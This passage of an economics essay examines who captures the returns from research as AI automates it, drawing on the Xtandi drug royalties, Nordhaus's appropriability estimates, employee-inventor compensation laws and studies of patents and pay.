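# Who will own the returns when AI automates scientific research

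## What the returns from research are and who claims them

The returns from research are the gains that follow from a discovery, such as longer lives from a new drug, cheaper steel from a better furnace, and profits for the companies that sell either. Customers gain when a product is worth more to them than its price. Firms, employees, universities, funders and investors receive their share as income. Patent law, contracts and competition between firms shape the split, and all of them developed around human researchers. AI systems now do a fast-growing share of research, which raises the question of who would receive the returns if they came to do most of it.

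The social return is everything society gains from a discovery, whoever receives it. The private return is the part that goes to the firms and people who produced or sold it. A discoverer can receive almost none of the private return. Louis Ignarro's studies of nitric oxide at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) led to Viagra, and Dennis Slamon's work there on breast cancer led to the drug Herceptin. UCLA never received a royalty on either drug, according to the Los Angeles Times' *UCLA will get hundreds of millions for rights to prostate cancer drug* (2016).

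Economists use "rent" to mean income above what it took to get a worker, investor or owner to take part. A chemist who would have done the job for $150,000 and receives $1 million has earned $850,000 of rent. In principle, a tax or a tougher bargain could move that $850,000 to somebody else without stopping the work. But people rarely agree on how much of a payment is rent, because nobody can observe the lowest pay the chemist would have accepted, and the hope of a windfall may be what attracted the chemist in the first place.

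A patent is a right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention, usually for 20 years from the application. In exchange, the applicant must publish how the invention works. A trade secret is valuable information that the law protects only while its holder takes care to keep it secret. It has no expiry date, but it gives no protection against a rival who works out the same thing independently. An assignment transfers an inventor's rights to someone else, usually an employer. A licence lets someone else use the invention on agreed terms without transferring ownership. Those terms often include a royalty, which is a payment usually set as a percentage of sales.

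### One drug, from grant to pharmacy

Xtandi is the brand name of enzalutamide, a drug for advanced prostate cancer. It is a good worked example because nearly every kind of claimant was involved in it, and more of the money than usual is on public record.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, and the US Army gave grants for the research at UCLA, according to the law firm Goodwin's *NIH again refuses to exercise march-in rights to control drug price* (2023). The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private research charity, also helped pay for it. Charles Sawyers worked out why prostate tumours stop responding to the older drugs, and Michael Jung's chemistry team designed and made a compound to get round the problem. UCLA patented the compound and in 2005 licensed it to Medivation, a San Francisco company. Medivation won approval from the US drug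 regulator in 2012 and sold the drug with a sub-licensee, Astellas of Tokyo. By 2015 worldwide sales had reached $1.9 billion a year.

Part of that came back as a royalty on the drug. UCLA held 43.875 percent of the royalty interest, according to Royalty Pharma (2016), an investment company that buys the rights to drug royalties. Eight researchers split 37.5 percent equally, and the Howard Hughes institute, a private funder, held the remaining 19 percent or so. The federal funders, the NIH and the Army, had no share.

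The Los Angeles Times puts the University of California's royalty income from Xtandi at $33.3 million in 2015, which is less than two cents for each dollar that customers spent. (Hoang (2016), writing in UCLA's student newspaper, dates the $33 million to 2014.) In March 2016 the three holders sold the royalty to Royalty Pharma for $1.14 billion, with more to follow if sales went well. About $520 million of the initial payment went to UCLA for research and scholarships. On their stated share, the eight researchers would have received some $53 million each before fees and taxes. UCLA's advisers recommended the sale because a price cut or a better drug could have shrunk the royalty at any time, a risk that Royalty Pharma took on.

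Five months later, Pfizer agreed to pay Medivation's shareholders $14 billion for the company, as the Los Angeles Times' *Pfizer to pay $14 billion for Medivation* (2016) reported. That is about twelve times what the royalty holders got. The comparison overstates Xtandi's value a little, since Medivation also owned the rights to another drug, talazoparib. The $14 billion was also not all rent, because Medivation had taken a laboratory compound through clinical trials and regulatory approval, a stage that costs far more than the original discovery and at which most candidate drugs fail.

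Patients and their insurers paid all of this money. Medivation charged $129,000 for a year's supply in 2016, according to Hoang. Insurers cover much of a bill like that, and for older Americans the insurer is usually Medicare, a federal programme. Medicare spent nearly $2 billion on Xtandi in 2020, according to a letter from members of Congress published by the Office of Senator Warren. The members call for government action on the price, which they put at up to six times what people pay in other rich countries. Their main complaint is that taxpayers funded the research and then paid again for the drug. US law lets a funding agency require that other firms get licences to an invention it helped to fund, a power called march-in rights. In March 2023, the NIH turned down a petition to use this power on Xtandi. The Petrie-Flom Center's *How soon could President Biden enable generic competition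 to Xtandi* (2023) quotes the agency's stated reasons, which included the short life left in the patents and the length of the procedure. The commentary criticises the decision and objects that the NIH ignored the statute's words about "reasonable terms".

Governments tax the money at most of these steps. Pfizer and Astellas owe tax on their profits, the researchers on their royalties, and many of Medivation's shareholders on their gains. Public universities and charities generally owe no tax on royalties. Since companies report their tax for the whole firm, not for each drug, outsiders cannot tell how much tax Xtandi has generated.

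Patients pay for Xtandi and also receive its health benefits. In a trial of men who had already had chemotherapy, the drug cut the risk of death by 37 percent compared with a placebo and lengthened median survival by 4.8 months. Among men who had not had chemotherapy, the figures were 23 percent and four months. Those extra months of life are a large part of the drug's social return, but they aren't recorded in anyone's accounts. The main patents were due to expire in 2027. Once cheap copies arrive, prices normally fall, and patients and insurers keep part of what the companies used to earn.

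### What "owning the returns" can mean

After 2016, three parties had different claims on Xtandi. UCLA held legal title through the patent, which let it decide who could use the compound. Royalty Pharma had a contractual right to a share of the income from sales, but did not hold the patent. Pfizer's shareholders owned a firm that profited from the drug under a licence, and their profit depended on the price, the sales force and the arrangement with Astellas as much as on the chemistry.

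The people with the least direct claim on the discovery received the largest sum. One successful drug is not enough to establish that this is typical, but it shows that the money from a discovery can be divided very differently from its ownership.

The distinction matters in practice for AI because a rule can change one kind of ownership without changing the others. Suppose courts refused all patents on inventions that an AI system devised without human help. Nobody would have title to those inventions or a patent royalty to sell. But a company with a factory, an approved product or a well-kept trade secret could still make money, and its shareholders would still own that money. Or suppose a government took a tenth of the shares in every AI company. The public would then own part of the profits but none of the discoveries. Whether a machine can be an inventor is a question about title, and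 the answer affects income less than the intensity of the debate suggests.

### How much of the research AI does

AI can play three roles in the chain, each larger than the last. In the first, AI is a tool that does a calculation or makes a prediction, while people choose the question and interpret the answer. AlphaFold 2, which predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence, works this way. In the second, AI proposes the idea and people test it. Co-Scientist, a system in which several AI agents generate, debate and rank biomedical hypotheses, is an example. In the third, AI runs the whole project. It chooses the question, designs the experiments, has them carried out, interprets the data and decides what to try next.

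A finer scale shows an important step within the deepest category. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) uses six levels, from 0 to 5. Levels 0 and 1 roughly correspond to the instrument, and Level 2 covers systems that propose ideas but need people to select and approve them. At Level 3, the system chooses and runs its own experiments, but people have fixed the question and the range of permitted actions. The system forms its own questions only at Level 4, within a broad field that people assign, and at Level 5 it decides which problems matter. King adds that autonomy is separate from importance, so a Level 3 system may make a major discovery and a Level 5 system may produce trivial results. The market value of a result therefore does not depend on the level, but the legal claims to it might, because at higher levels it is harder to identify a person who had the idea.

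OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (February 2026) describes a good example of Level 3. OpenAI connected its model GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory at the biotechnology firm Ginkgo Bioworks to find a cheaper recipe for making proteins outside living cells. GPT-5 designed a batch of experiments, the robots ran it, and the model used the data to design the next batch. After six rounds and more than 36,000 reactions, the cost of making the protein was 40 percent below the best earlier result. However, people chose the goal, handled the reagents and improved the laboratory protocols, and OpenAI tried only one protein.

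By September a group at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden had gone somewhat further, with a system that studies brewer's yeast. *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) reports that the researchers supplied information on the yeast's genome and metabolism, along with earlier studies. The system then identified promising questions, recommended experiments, evaluated the outcomes and refined its picture of the organism. The new part is that the system chooses the questions, though only about yeast. King is the senior author of both the study and the six-level scale, and has good reason to be enthusiastic about such machines. Even so, King and a co-author, Ievgeniia Tiukova, expect them to augment scientists for now, not replace them.

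It is unclear how typical the Chalmers system is. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, notes that laboratories have confirmed several findings by AI systems, but calls the full cycle from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis "still often anecdotal". The obstacle is checking the hypotheses, because biological experiments are slow and expensive and give only partial answers. Mathematics has moved faster because a computer can test a candidate proof or program at almost no cost. In October 2026 OpenAI released a set of results from an internal model, many of them with formal versions that a computer can check.

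The best numbers come from AI companies' research on AI itself, where the work is mostly code and the companies can observe their own staff. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) covers tasks that its researchers handed to AI agents. In October, agents completed without human help an estimated 46 percent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13 to 35 percent, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Success also varied with the kind of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves a finished model to users. OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed what they delegate. If they got better at choosing suitable tasks, some of the rise reflects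 their judgement rather than the agents' ability.

Anthropic, a rival company, also reports an increase, though it uses a different measure. It estimates that its model Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) explains that leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt, under human supervision, and that the measure relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

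Neither figure is a share of discoveries. OpenAI's earlier report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), says that people still set the company's research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. That may be changing too. OpenAI's researchers sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and credited them to people, but said that the company's coding agent had helped produce key insights for the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

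The claim that AI makes most discoveries is therefore a premise to examine, and no measurement yet establishes it for science as a whole. Even if AI performed a much higher share of research tasks, that would not establish it. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones 2025) models AI's effect on a research field as the product of three things: the share of tasks AI performs, its productivity at them, and the strength of the bottlenecks, which are the steps that limit the whole process however fast the others become. Development and approval were a bottleneck for Xtandi, taking seven years after UCLA licensed the compound in 2005 before Medivation could sell it. Even if an AI system had designed the same molecule in an afternoon, somebody would still have had to run the trials.

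## How much of an invention's value the innovator keeps

The claimants on Xtandi divided only the money that customers paid for it, but much of an invention's value never reaches the innovator as money. Appropriability is the fraction of an invention's value that the innovator can keep. *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (Nordhaus, 2004) gives the best-known estimate for a whole economy, about 2.2 percent for the United States. People often quote that number without mentioning how little Nordhaus counted as the innovator's gain.

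### From a cheaper process to a profit margin

Suppose every firm in an industry makes a part for $100, and competition holds the price at $100. One firm then finds a way to make it for $90. If nobody could copy the process, the firm could charge just under $100 and keep nearly the whole saving. Nordhaus assumes the firm can keep only a fraction, α. If α is 0.2, the firm charges $92, so it keeps $2 of the saving on each part and its customers get the other $8.

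The innovator's $2 declines over time as patents expire, rivals copy the process or find a way around it, and somebody eventually brings out a better part. Together, these shrink the innovator's fraction at a yearly rate λ, so that after θ years it is αe^(−λθ). If λ is 0.08, the $2 falls to $1.34 after five years and 90 cents after ten.

Real industries get a stream of improvements. At any moment, innovators are collecting a fresh slice of this year's saving and worn-down slices of earlier ones. If productivity grows at a steady rate h*, the slices add up to a steady margin of profit over cost:

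μ* = αh* / (λ − h*)

To illustrate the formula, Nordhaus sets α at 0.2, λ at 0.08 and h* at 0.018. That gives a margin of 0.0036 divided by 0.062, or 5.8 percent, so a part that costs $100 to make sells for $105.80. In a simulation where inventions arrived in irregular bursts, the average margin was lower, at 4.3 percent. The margin jumped after each big invention and shrank in the years between.

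### Where the 2.2 percent comes from

Nordhaus estimated α, the share of an invention's value that the innovator keeps, by comparing profit margins with productivity growth in official figures on US business outside farming from 1948 to 2001. Margins were only a little higher when productivity grew fast, which suggests that innovators kept little of the value they created. Eight versions of the comparison put α between about 6 and 10 percent, and he chose 7 percent as his central figure.

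He assumed the decay rate λ rather than measuring it, because the data could not separate it from α and tracking margins from year to year produced negative decay rates, which make no sense. The assumed 20 percent a year fits the rate at which patent holders stop paying to renew their patents. Other researchers' estimates ran from 10 to 25 percent. The choice has little effect on estimated profits because a higher assumed λ leads to a higher estimate of α, and the two roughly offset each other. Across assumptions from 10 to 40 percent, innovators' excess profits average between 0.5 and 0.6 percent of output.

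Seven percent is the innovator's share in the first year only. At 20 percent decay it falls to 2.6 percent after five years and below 1 percent after ten, while society's gain carries on. Nordhaus added up both streams, with the economy growing at 3 percent a year and future money discounted at 10 percent, and arrived at 2.2 percent. His other estimates ran from 1.3 to 3.3 percent. (The simplest version of the sum gives 1.8 percent with α at exactly 7 percent. It gives 2.2 percent with α at 8.3 percent, the average of the eight estimates.)

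The measure counts only rent, meaning profit above the normal return to investment and risk, so the full private return is larger. If a firm spends $1 billion on research and earns back the $1 billion plus an ordinary return, it contributes nothing to the 2.2 percent. The measure also misses any rent that employees receive as higher pay, since wages count as a cost. International trade in ideas makes the estimate less certain. American productivity benefits from foreign inventions whose profits go abroad, while American inventors also earn money overseas. It is hard to tell which effect is bigger.

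The 2.2 percent estimate still appears in policy arguments. *How Schumpeterian Profits Create a Virtuous Cycle of Innovation* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, quotes it to defend large profits and adds that successful products have to pay for the failures. Only 13.8 percent of drugs that enter clinical trials win US approval. That is a fair point about one company's profit on a single drug. But the profits of business as a whole already include the losses on failed projects, so deducting the failures from the 2.2 percent would count them twice.

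### Why drugs and crops differ

The share of an invention's value that innovators keep varies widely between industries, which an average for all business doesn't show. Drug companies earn high profits and appear to keep a substantial part of their products' value while the patents last. Farming has had very fast productivity growth, but neither farmers nor the makers of farm machinery have become especially profitable. A better weather forecast helps every farmer, so none gains an advantage over the others and the saving lowers food prices.

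High profits can still be a small share of an invention's value. Philipson and Jena (2005), in *Who Benefits from New Medical Technologies?*, estimated that the HIV drugs introduced from the late 1980s onwards gained their makers $63 billion and patients $1.33 trillion, so the makers kept about 5 percent. The drugs were expensive, but the extra years of life were worth far more than the price. The $63 billion is sales minus production costs, without subtracting research costs, so the share would be even lower on Nordhaus's definition. The share also depends on the value placed on the extra years, and would rise to about 9 percent if they were worth half as much.

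The gains from farm innovation don't always end up in cheaper food. *Valuing Product Innovation* (Ciliberto, Moschini and Perry, 2019) studied American corn and soybean seed engineered to survive weedkiller or resist insects. From 2007 to 2011 the new traits generated $5.18 billion a year in gains, and seed manufacturers took 56 percent. They could take that much mostly because patents and sales contracts stopped farmers from saving the new seed. Soybeans breed true, so a farmer can replant part of last year's harvest, and before engineered seed arrived, saved seed accounted for more than a quarter of soybean planting. The 56 percent is extra revenue before the cost of developing the traits, so it isn't comparable with the 2.2 percent figure.

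### What society gets for each dollar of research

A share means little without the size of the whole. Jones and Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, found a simple way to estimate it. Imagine that a country stops all research for one year and then picks up exactly where it left off. It saves a year's research budget, but it reaches every later level of income a year late. The social return on each dollar is the value of avoiding that delay, divided by the budget:

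ρ = (g/r) / (x/y)

Here g is the growth rate of income per person, r is the discount rate, and x/y is research and development (R&D) spending as a share of national income. The calculation for the United States sets g at 1.8 percent, r at 5 percent and x/y at 2.7 percent. A permanent 1.8 percent gain in income has a present value of 36 percent of a year's income. The R&D that produces it costs 2.7 percent of a year's income, so each dollar spent returns $13.30.

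This estimate can be criticized for crediting R&D with all economic growth, so Jones and Summers correct it one factor at a time. Assuming a ten-year wait for the benefits cuts the return to $8.10. Counting the new equipment that firms must buy to use the inventions cuts the original figure to $5.30, or to $4.00 under the harshest assumptions. Other corrections raise it, because official statistics miss much of the improvement in products and nearly all the value of living longer. Jones and Summers regard $5 as conservative and think $20 is possible. Innovation Growth Lab's *Measuring the Social Returns of R&D Investment* (2026), a review of the evidence, reports the same range in pounds.

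All of these figures are averages over existing research, and the next dollar spent on research may return less. Jones and Summers estimate that it would return between $3.70 and $11.40, under a range of assumptions about whether ideas get harder to find.

The two calculations can be roughly combined, using the conservative figure of $5. The first dollar repays the investors with a normal return, and 2.2 percent of $5 adds 11 cents of excess profit. Firms would then keep $1.11 out of $5, or 22 percent. *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?*, by Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen, reached a similar estimate from data on American companies up to 2015. It found that an extra dollar of R&D returns about four times as much to society as to the firm that spends it, up from three times in the 1980s. The match is partly luck, since the methods and discount rates differ and governments pay for some of the research.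 Still, the combined calculation explains how one economist can put the innovator's share at 2 percent and another at 25 percent without either being wrong.

If AI produced the same discoveries for half the money, the baseline return would double to $26.60 for each dollar. A smaller share of the gain would be needed to cover the cost of the research. The rest could become lower prices or higher rents, depending heavily on how fast rivals catch up.

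### Faster discovery against faster imitation

The table starts from the illustration with a 5.8 percent margin and varies the speeds, holding α at 0.2. Only the first row comes from Nordhaus.

| Case | h* | λ | Margin over cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original illustration | 0.018 | 0.08 | 5.8% |
| Discovery twice as fast | 0.036 | 0.08 | 16.4% |
| Discovery and imitation twice as fast | 0.036 | 0.16 | 5.8% |
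| Only imitation twice as fast | 0.018 | 0.16 | 2.5% |
| Discovery four times as fast | 0.072 | 0.08 | 180% |

Doubling the pace of discovery alone nearly triples the margin, because innovators add new savings before the old ones wear off. If imitation doubles too, the margin returns to 5.8 percent. Any equal speed-up of both leaves the margin unchanged, because when λ stays at k times h*, the h* cancels out of the formula and the margin is α/(k − 1).

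In this model, automated research raises profit margins only if imitation speeds up by less than discovery does. The two are likely to speed up together, because if one firm's AI can find a better process in a week, a rival's AI can probably find a substitute soon afterwards, unless a patent, secrecy or the need for some scarce resource prevents it.

The innovator's share of each discovery falls even if the margin stays the same. Firms in the third row earn the same margin from twice as many improvements, but each improvement pays off for half as long. With the US estimates, raising λ from 20 to 40 percent and changing nothing else would cut the innovators' share from 2.2 percent to about 1.2 percent.

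The last row shows a limit of the formula. Nordhaus describes α as the upper limit on the margin, but that is true only while h* is less than half of λ. As h* approaches λ, the margin grows without bound. When the two are equal the formula divides by zero, and when h* is larger it gives a negative number. It fails there because costs are falling faster than innovators lose their hold on past savings, so old profits keep growing relative to cost and the margin never settles. Prices would still fall, but only about as fast as imitation allowed. The derivation also assumes small improvements, whereas a huge cost cut would change how much people buy and which price is most profitable for the innovator. The formula is a reasonable guide if research goes twice as fast, but a poor one for an economy where costs halve every year.

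The best current evidence on λ in a fast-moving field comes from AI models. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) tracks weekly sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to competing models. A leading version lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period and 96 percent within a year, which corresponds to a decay rate of about 3.2 a year, against the 0.2 that Nordhaus assumed. Newer versions from rival companies took about four fifths of the lost share. The capability lead that a company carries into its next versions lasted longer, fading at 0.5 to 0.7 a year, still two to four times the official US rates for comparable R&D.

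Zhang and colleagues also found that a version loses share in proportion to how fast its rivals improve. This means that λ rises with the industry's own h*, and under that condition faster discovery does not change the margin.

The 3.2 figure does not apply to everything an AI might discover. OpenRouter's customers can switch models by changing one line of code, yet even there the speed at which models lost share varied, and models lost no share among people using them for translation. Revenue can also hold up while share falls. The market grew about twelvefold over a typical leading version's first year, so the median version still on sale at the end of that year earned only 8 percent less than before. A new drug should hold its position for much longer, because a rival can't replace it without years of trials.

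### Whether a small share can still make a fortune

Innovators who keep only two percent of an invention's value can still make enormous fortunes if the total gain is large enough. Nordhaus (2005) argued in *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* that investors tend to overestimate how much of the gain will become profit. The alchemist's error was to suppose that gold would stay scarce once anybody could make it. Nordhaus thought that buyers of technology shares in the 1990s had made the same error by assuming that rapid progress would all turn into profit.

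The 2004 paper gives an example in which a technology sector makes up 5 percent of a $10 trillion economy and its productivity grows 15 percent a year. If entrepreneurs kept most of the gain, the value of their firms would rise by $5.8 trillion, close to the stock market's rise between 1995 and 2000. (The text gives "most" as 90 percent, but a footnote gives it as half.) If they kept 7 percent, the value would rise by $410 billion.

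Nordhaus meant the smaller number to lower expectations, and it does so for share prices but not for personal fortunes. The $410 billion comes on top of a normal return, and if a thousand founders and investors held all of it, they would have $410 million each. The model doesn't determine how many people share the profit. An innovator can also earn more from a smaller share. If the share halved while the total gain grew tenfold, the innovator would end up with five times as much.

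The paper also estimates that, across the whole economy, a permanent rise in productivity growth from 1 to 2 percent a year would raise the present value of innovators' excess profits from 4.8 to 10.8 percent of a year's output. In a $10 trillion economy, that is an extra $600 billion for shareholders. The estimate holds α and λ constant, so it overstates shareholders' gain if imitation also speeds up.

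Owners have done better since then than Nordhaus expected. His data stop in 2001, and Amazon and Alphabet, both founded in the 1990s, each became worth more than $1 trillion. Part of that value is a normal return on later investment, and part comes from market positions that have little to do with any single invention. But their valuations still suggest that an economy-wide average, across thousands of firms that compete away most of their gains, is a poor guide to what a few well-protected firms can keep.

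## How firms and their employees divide the gains

Nordhaus's 2.2 percent figure leaves out what employees gain from an invention through higher pay. When a valuable patent raises a small American firm's earnings, about 29 cents of each extra dollar goes to its employees, including many who are not inventors.

### What a valuable patent does to pay

Firms that invent a lot may pay well for reasons other than their inventions, such as hiring better people. To account for this, Kline, Petkova and colleagues (2019), in *Who Profits from Patents?*, compared firms applying for a patent for the first time whose applications the US patent office initially allowed with those whose applications it initially rejected. They used tax records to track each firm's profits and each worker's pay.

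Before the patent decision, the two groups of firms had similar finances and trends, and little about a firm predicted the outcome. Rejected applicants can amend their applications and often win the patent later, so the comparison probably understates what a patent is worth, though not necessarily the workers' share of it.

Most patents are worth very little. Kline and colleagues estimated the value of each application from facts known when the firm filed it, using share-price reactions to patents at listed companies. Applications with a low estimated value had no detectable effect on profits or pay. Among the top fifth of applications, an initial allowance raised the firm's surplus (pay plus profit before interest, tax and depreciation) by about $12,400 per worker a year and average pay by about $3,700.

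People who already worked at the firm in the year of the patent application gained much more than the average worker. Their pay rose by about $7,800 a year, or 11 percent, which is roughly 61 cents for each extra dollar of surplus per worker. That figure is the average gain for one of these longer-serving workers, not the group's share of the whole surplus. Colleagues who joined later gained much less, so the average across all workers was 29 cents. Excluding everyone who had ever been named as an inventor on a patent application reduces the 61 cents only to 48 cents. The gains went mainly to men and to people in the top half of the firm's pay scale. Starting pay for new hires did not change detectably.

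Kline and colleagues explain this pattern by the cost of replacing people. A firm can hire a newcomer at the market wage, but it also has to find and train them, which is expensive when the work is specialised and secret. It will therefore pay its existing staff something extra to stay. In their model the extra is:

w_I − w_m = [η / (1 + η)] × c′

Here w_I is the wage of an existing worker, w_m is the wage of a new hire, c′ is the cost of recruiting and training one more person, and η measures how strongly extra pay persuades people to stay. If η is 3, existing workers receive extra pay equal to three quarters of the cost of replacing them. If c′ is zero, they receive nothing extra, however profitable the firm is. A patent raises pay because it leads the firm to expand, and the faster the firm hires, the more it costs to find and train each additional recruit.

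They estimate that replacing a worker at one of these firms costs about as much as a new hire earns in a year, and that existing workers capture 73 percent of that cost. In support of the explanation, the groups whose pay rose most also became the most likely to stay. People who left had no comparable gain, which suggests the patent had not simply revealed their talent to other employers. However, the median firm had only 17 employees, and the sample excludes firms with revenue of $100 million or more, so the 29-cent estimate may not apply to a company like Pfizer.

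### How Finnish firms split the pay rise

Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues (2018), in *On the Returns to Invention within Firms*, studied who inside the firm receives the extra pay. They matched inventors and their co-workers in Finland with men who had never worked alongside an inventor but were similar in age, education, region, firm size and score on the intelligence test that Finnish conscripts take. They then followed everyone's pay for up to ten years after the patent application.

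| Group | Average pay rise after the application | Share of the total pay gain |
|---|---|---|
| Inventors | 5.1% | 7.9% |
| Entrepreneurs | 27.9% | 44.6% |
| Blue-collar workers | 2.3% | 25.7% |
| White-collar workers | 2.1% | 21.8% |

Each blue-collar worker got a small raise, but there were so many of them that together they received over three times as much as the inventors. Pay for entrepreneurs, defined here as people who own at least half the firm, dipped in the years before the patent application, perhaps because they took less pay to fund the invention. Part of their later raise may therefore make up for that lost pay.

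The entrepreneurs' figure is also the least certain. When Aghion and colleagues excluded people whose firm had no recorded number of employees, which removed a fifth of the entrepreneurs' sample, the estimated pay rise for entrepreneurs fell to about 13 percent and was no longer statistically significant. With that estimate, the entrepreneurs' share would be nearer a quarter and the inventors' about a tenth.

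The Finnish 8 percent and the American 29 cents cannot meaningfully be multiplied to find the inventor's share of each dollar, because the two studies divide different totals and measure different effects. The total that Aghion and colleagues call the private return in Finland contains only wage gains, and leaves out profits that firms kept or paid as dividends. Kline and colleagues divide pay and profit together in their American study. They also compare firms that all had an invention and differed only in the patent office's first decision, so they measure what legal protection adds. The Finnish study compares people at inventing firms with people elsewhere, which mixes the value of the invention with the value of the patent. It also covers only men born in 1961 or later.

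### Laws that entitle inventors to payment

In the United States, an employee's reward for an invention depends mostly on the employment contract, which usually assigns inventions to the employer in advance. Universities commonly promise their inventors a share of royalties, but companies rarely do. Some countries give employees a legal right to payment for their inventions on top of their salary. Harhoff and Hoisl, in *Institutionalized Incentives for Ingenuity*, describe Germany as one of the few with fairly precise rules for calculating the amount.

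Germany's *Employee Inventions Act* (1957) requires employees to report any invention that comes out of their work. The invention passes to the employer unless the employer releases it within four months. If it passes, the employee has a right to "reasonable compensation", which they cannot sign away in advance. An employer that keeps the invention secret instead of patenting it still has to pay. The German patent office, the DPMA, publishes the Act in English.

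The employee's payment is the invention's value to the employer multiplied by a "share factor" for the employee's part in it. One way to estimate the value is by the licence fee an outsider would have paid. According to a presentation from the German chemical industry association VCI, the share factor depends on who set the task, how far the company's resources helped to solve it, and the employee's position. A research manager who solves an assigned problem with company equipment therefore gets a lower factor than a technician who spots and solves a problem alone. If the invention would have earned €1 million in licence fees and the factor is 15 percent, the employee receives €150,000.

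Japan's patent law also entitles employees to a reasonable benefit when an invention passes to the employer. In 2004 the Tokyo District Court ordered the chemical company Nichia to pay its former researcher Shuji Nakamura 20 billion yen, then about $190 million, for an invention used to make blue LEDs. Nichia appealed, and the two sides settled a year later for about 840 million yen. Japan has since amended the law to give more weight to the payment rules a company agrees with its staff.

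British law is harder on employees, who can claim compensation only if the invention or its patent is of "outstanding benefit" to the employer. In 1982 Ian Shanks joined a research subsidiary of Unilever on £18,000 a year to develop sensors for industrial processes. That October, at home, Shanks built a device for measuring glucose in blood, using plastic film, bulldog clips and slides from a daughter's toy microscope kit. Unilever had little interest in glucose testing, but other companies did, and Unilever eventually made about £24 million from licensing and selling the patents.

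Shanks applied for compensation in 2006. A hearing officer refused it, partly because Unilever earned far more from products such as Viennetta ice cream. In *Shanks v Unilever Plc and others* (2019), the UK Supreme Court rejected that comparison. It held that Unilever's benefit from the invention should be compared with its benefit from other patents from the same research subsidiary, and found that it stood out among them. Shanks had asked for 10 to 20 percent. The court accepted the hearing officer's figure of 5 percent, or £1.2 million, and raised it to £2 million for inflation. It was only the second successful claim under the British law, according to Simmons & Simmons' *A big day for employee-inventors* (2019).

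### When the employee's part is a prompt

Suppose a chemist asks their employer's AI system for a coating that resists salt water, and the system returns a formula that works. Any right to extra payment depends on whether the law treats the chemist as an inventor. In *DABUS* (2024), Germany's highest civil court, the Bundesgerichtshof, held that only a human can be an inventor, and that an applicant can and must name one even when an AI system helped to find the invention. The judges thought there would always be somebody to name. They wrote that no system yet looks for technical solutions entirely without human preparation or influence, in a passage quoted in Mondaq's *German High Court Rules AI-Generated Inventions Can Receive Patent Protection*.

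An employer that wants a German patent therefore has to name a person as the inventor, and if that person is an employee, they have a right to payment. The payment would probably be smaller, though, because the share factor falls as the company's resources contribute more to the invention, and an AI system that the employer pays for is a company resource. British law similarly weighs the employee's effort and skill against the facilities that the employer provided.

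Shanks won under the British test because the glucose patents stood out from everything else the laboratory had produced. If AI made £24 million inventions routine there, such inventions would no longer stand out, and their inventors would not qualify.

Employees could receive a smaller share of each invention's value and still earn more in total. If the German share factor fell from 15 to 3 percent, but the chemist's prompts led to ten times as many inventions of the same value, the payments would double. For total payments to rise at the lower share, the number of inventions would have to grow more than fivefold, assuming the new inventions didn't compete with each other and lower their value.

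The right to payment could also disappear. According to Germany's submission to WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property, German courts do not recognise people as joint inventors if their contribution had no real influence on the solution or if they were only following instructions. An employee who types a manager's question into an AI system would seem to fall under that rule. The arbitration board at Germany's patent office, the DPMA (2025), reasons that wages already pay in full for the technical solution itself. The right to the patent is different because it belongs first to the inventor. An employee who isn't an inventor has no such right to transfer to the firm, and so receives only a salary. If no human qualified as the inventor, the firm might be unable to get a valid patent, but it could keep the solution secret and owe nobody extra payment.

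### How automation changes the cost of replacing people

Much of the extra pay that Kline and colleagues found went to people who had never been inventors, and they received it because replacing them was costly, not because a statute required it. AI could reduce that cost even where it does none of the inventing. Suppose a new hire earns $80,000 and replacing an existing researcher costs another $80,000. If the researcher receives 73 percent of the replacement cost, that adds $58,400 to the market wage. If an AI system could use all the laboratory's notebooks to train a newcomer in weeks, and this cut the replacement cost to $20,000, the premium would fall to $14,600, even though the patent was worth as much as before. The premium would fall further if rival firms also automated and made fewer job offers, because the 73 percent share depends on how likely researchers are to leave.

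The researchers who keep their jobs might become harder to replace. If three people ran a laboratory that used to need thirty, losing one could stop a third of the work. Each might then receive a premium of $100,000, compared with $20,000 for each of the original thirty. But the firm would pay $300,000 in premiums instead of $600,000, so more of the gain would go to its owners.

Firms also have an added reason to automate jobs that pay more than the worker could earn elsewhere. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025) model this incentive in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*. Suppose a worker earns $135,000 but could earn only $100,000 in another job, and a machine can do the work for $120,000. The firm saves $15,000 by buying the machine and the worker loses $35,000, so together they are $20,000 worse off. At a wage of $100,000, the firm would have kept the worker.

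The 35 percent premium in this example is Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimate for the jobs that Americans lost to automation between 1980 and 2016. Losing these premiums explains about a fifth of the fall in relative wages among the groups most exposed to automation. The losses were largest between the 70th and 95th percentiles of pay within each group, among people who had earned well for their age and education. Acemoglu and Restrepo also estimate that the waste from automating the wrong jobs cancelled 60 to 90 percent of automation's productivity gains.

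Researchers may fare differently. The study mostly covered the automation of factory and office work, and the workers most exposed to it had no college degree. The model also treats each job's premium as fixed, whereas in Kline and colleagues' model the premium changes with the cost of replacement. Most importantly, Acemoglu and Restrepo do not count high pay for specialised skills as rent. If five companies would each pay a scientist $1 million, that salary is no more than the going rate. A machine that did the same work for less would still cost the scientist a lot of money, but it wouldn't be wasteful like the $120,000 machine.

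### Why some scientists' pay has risen

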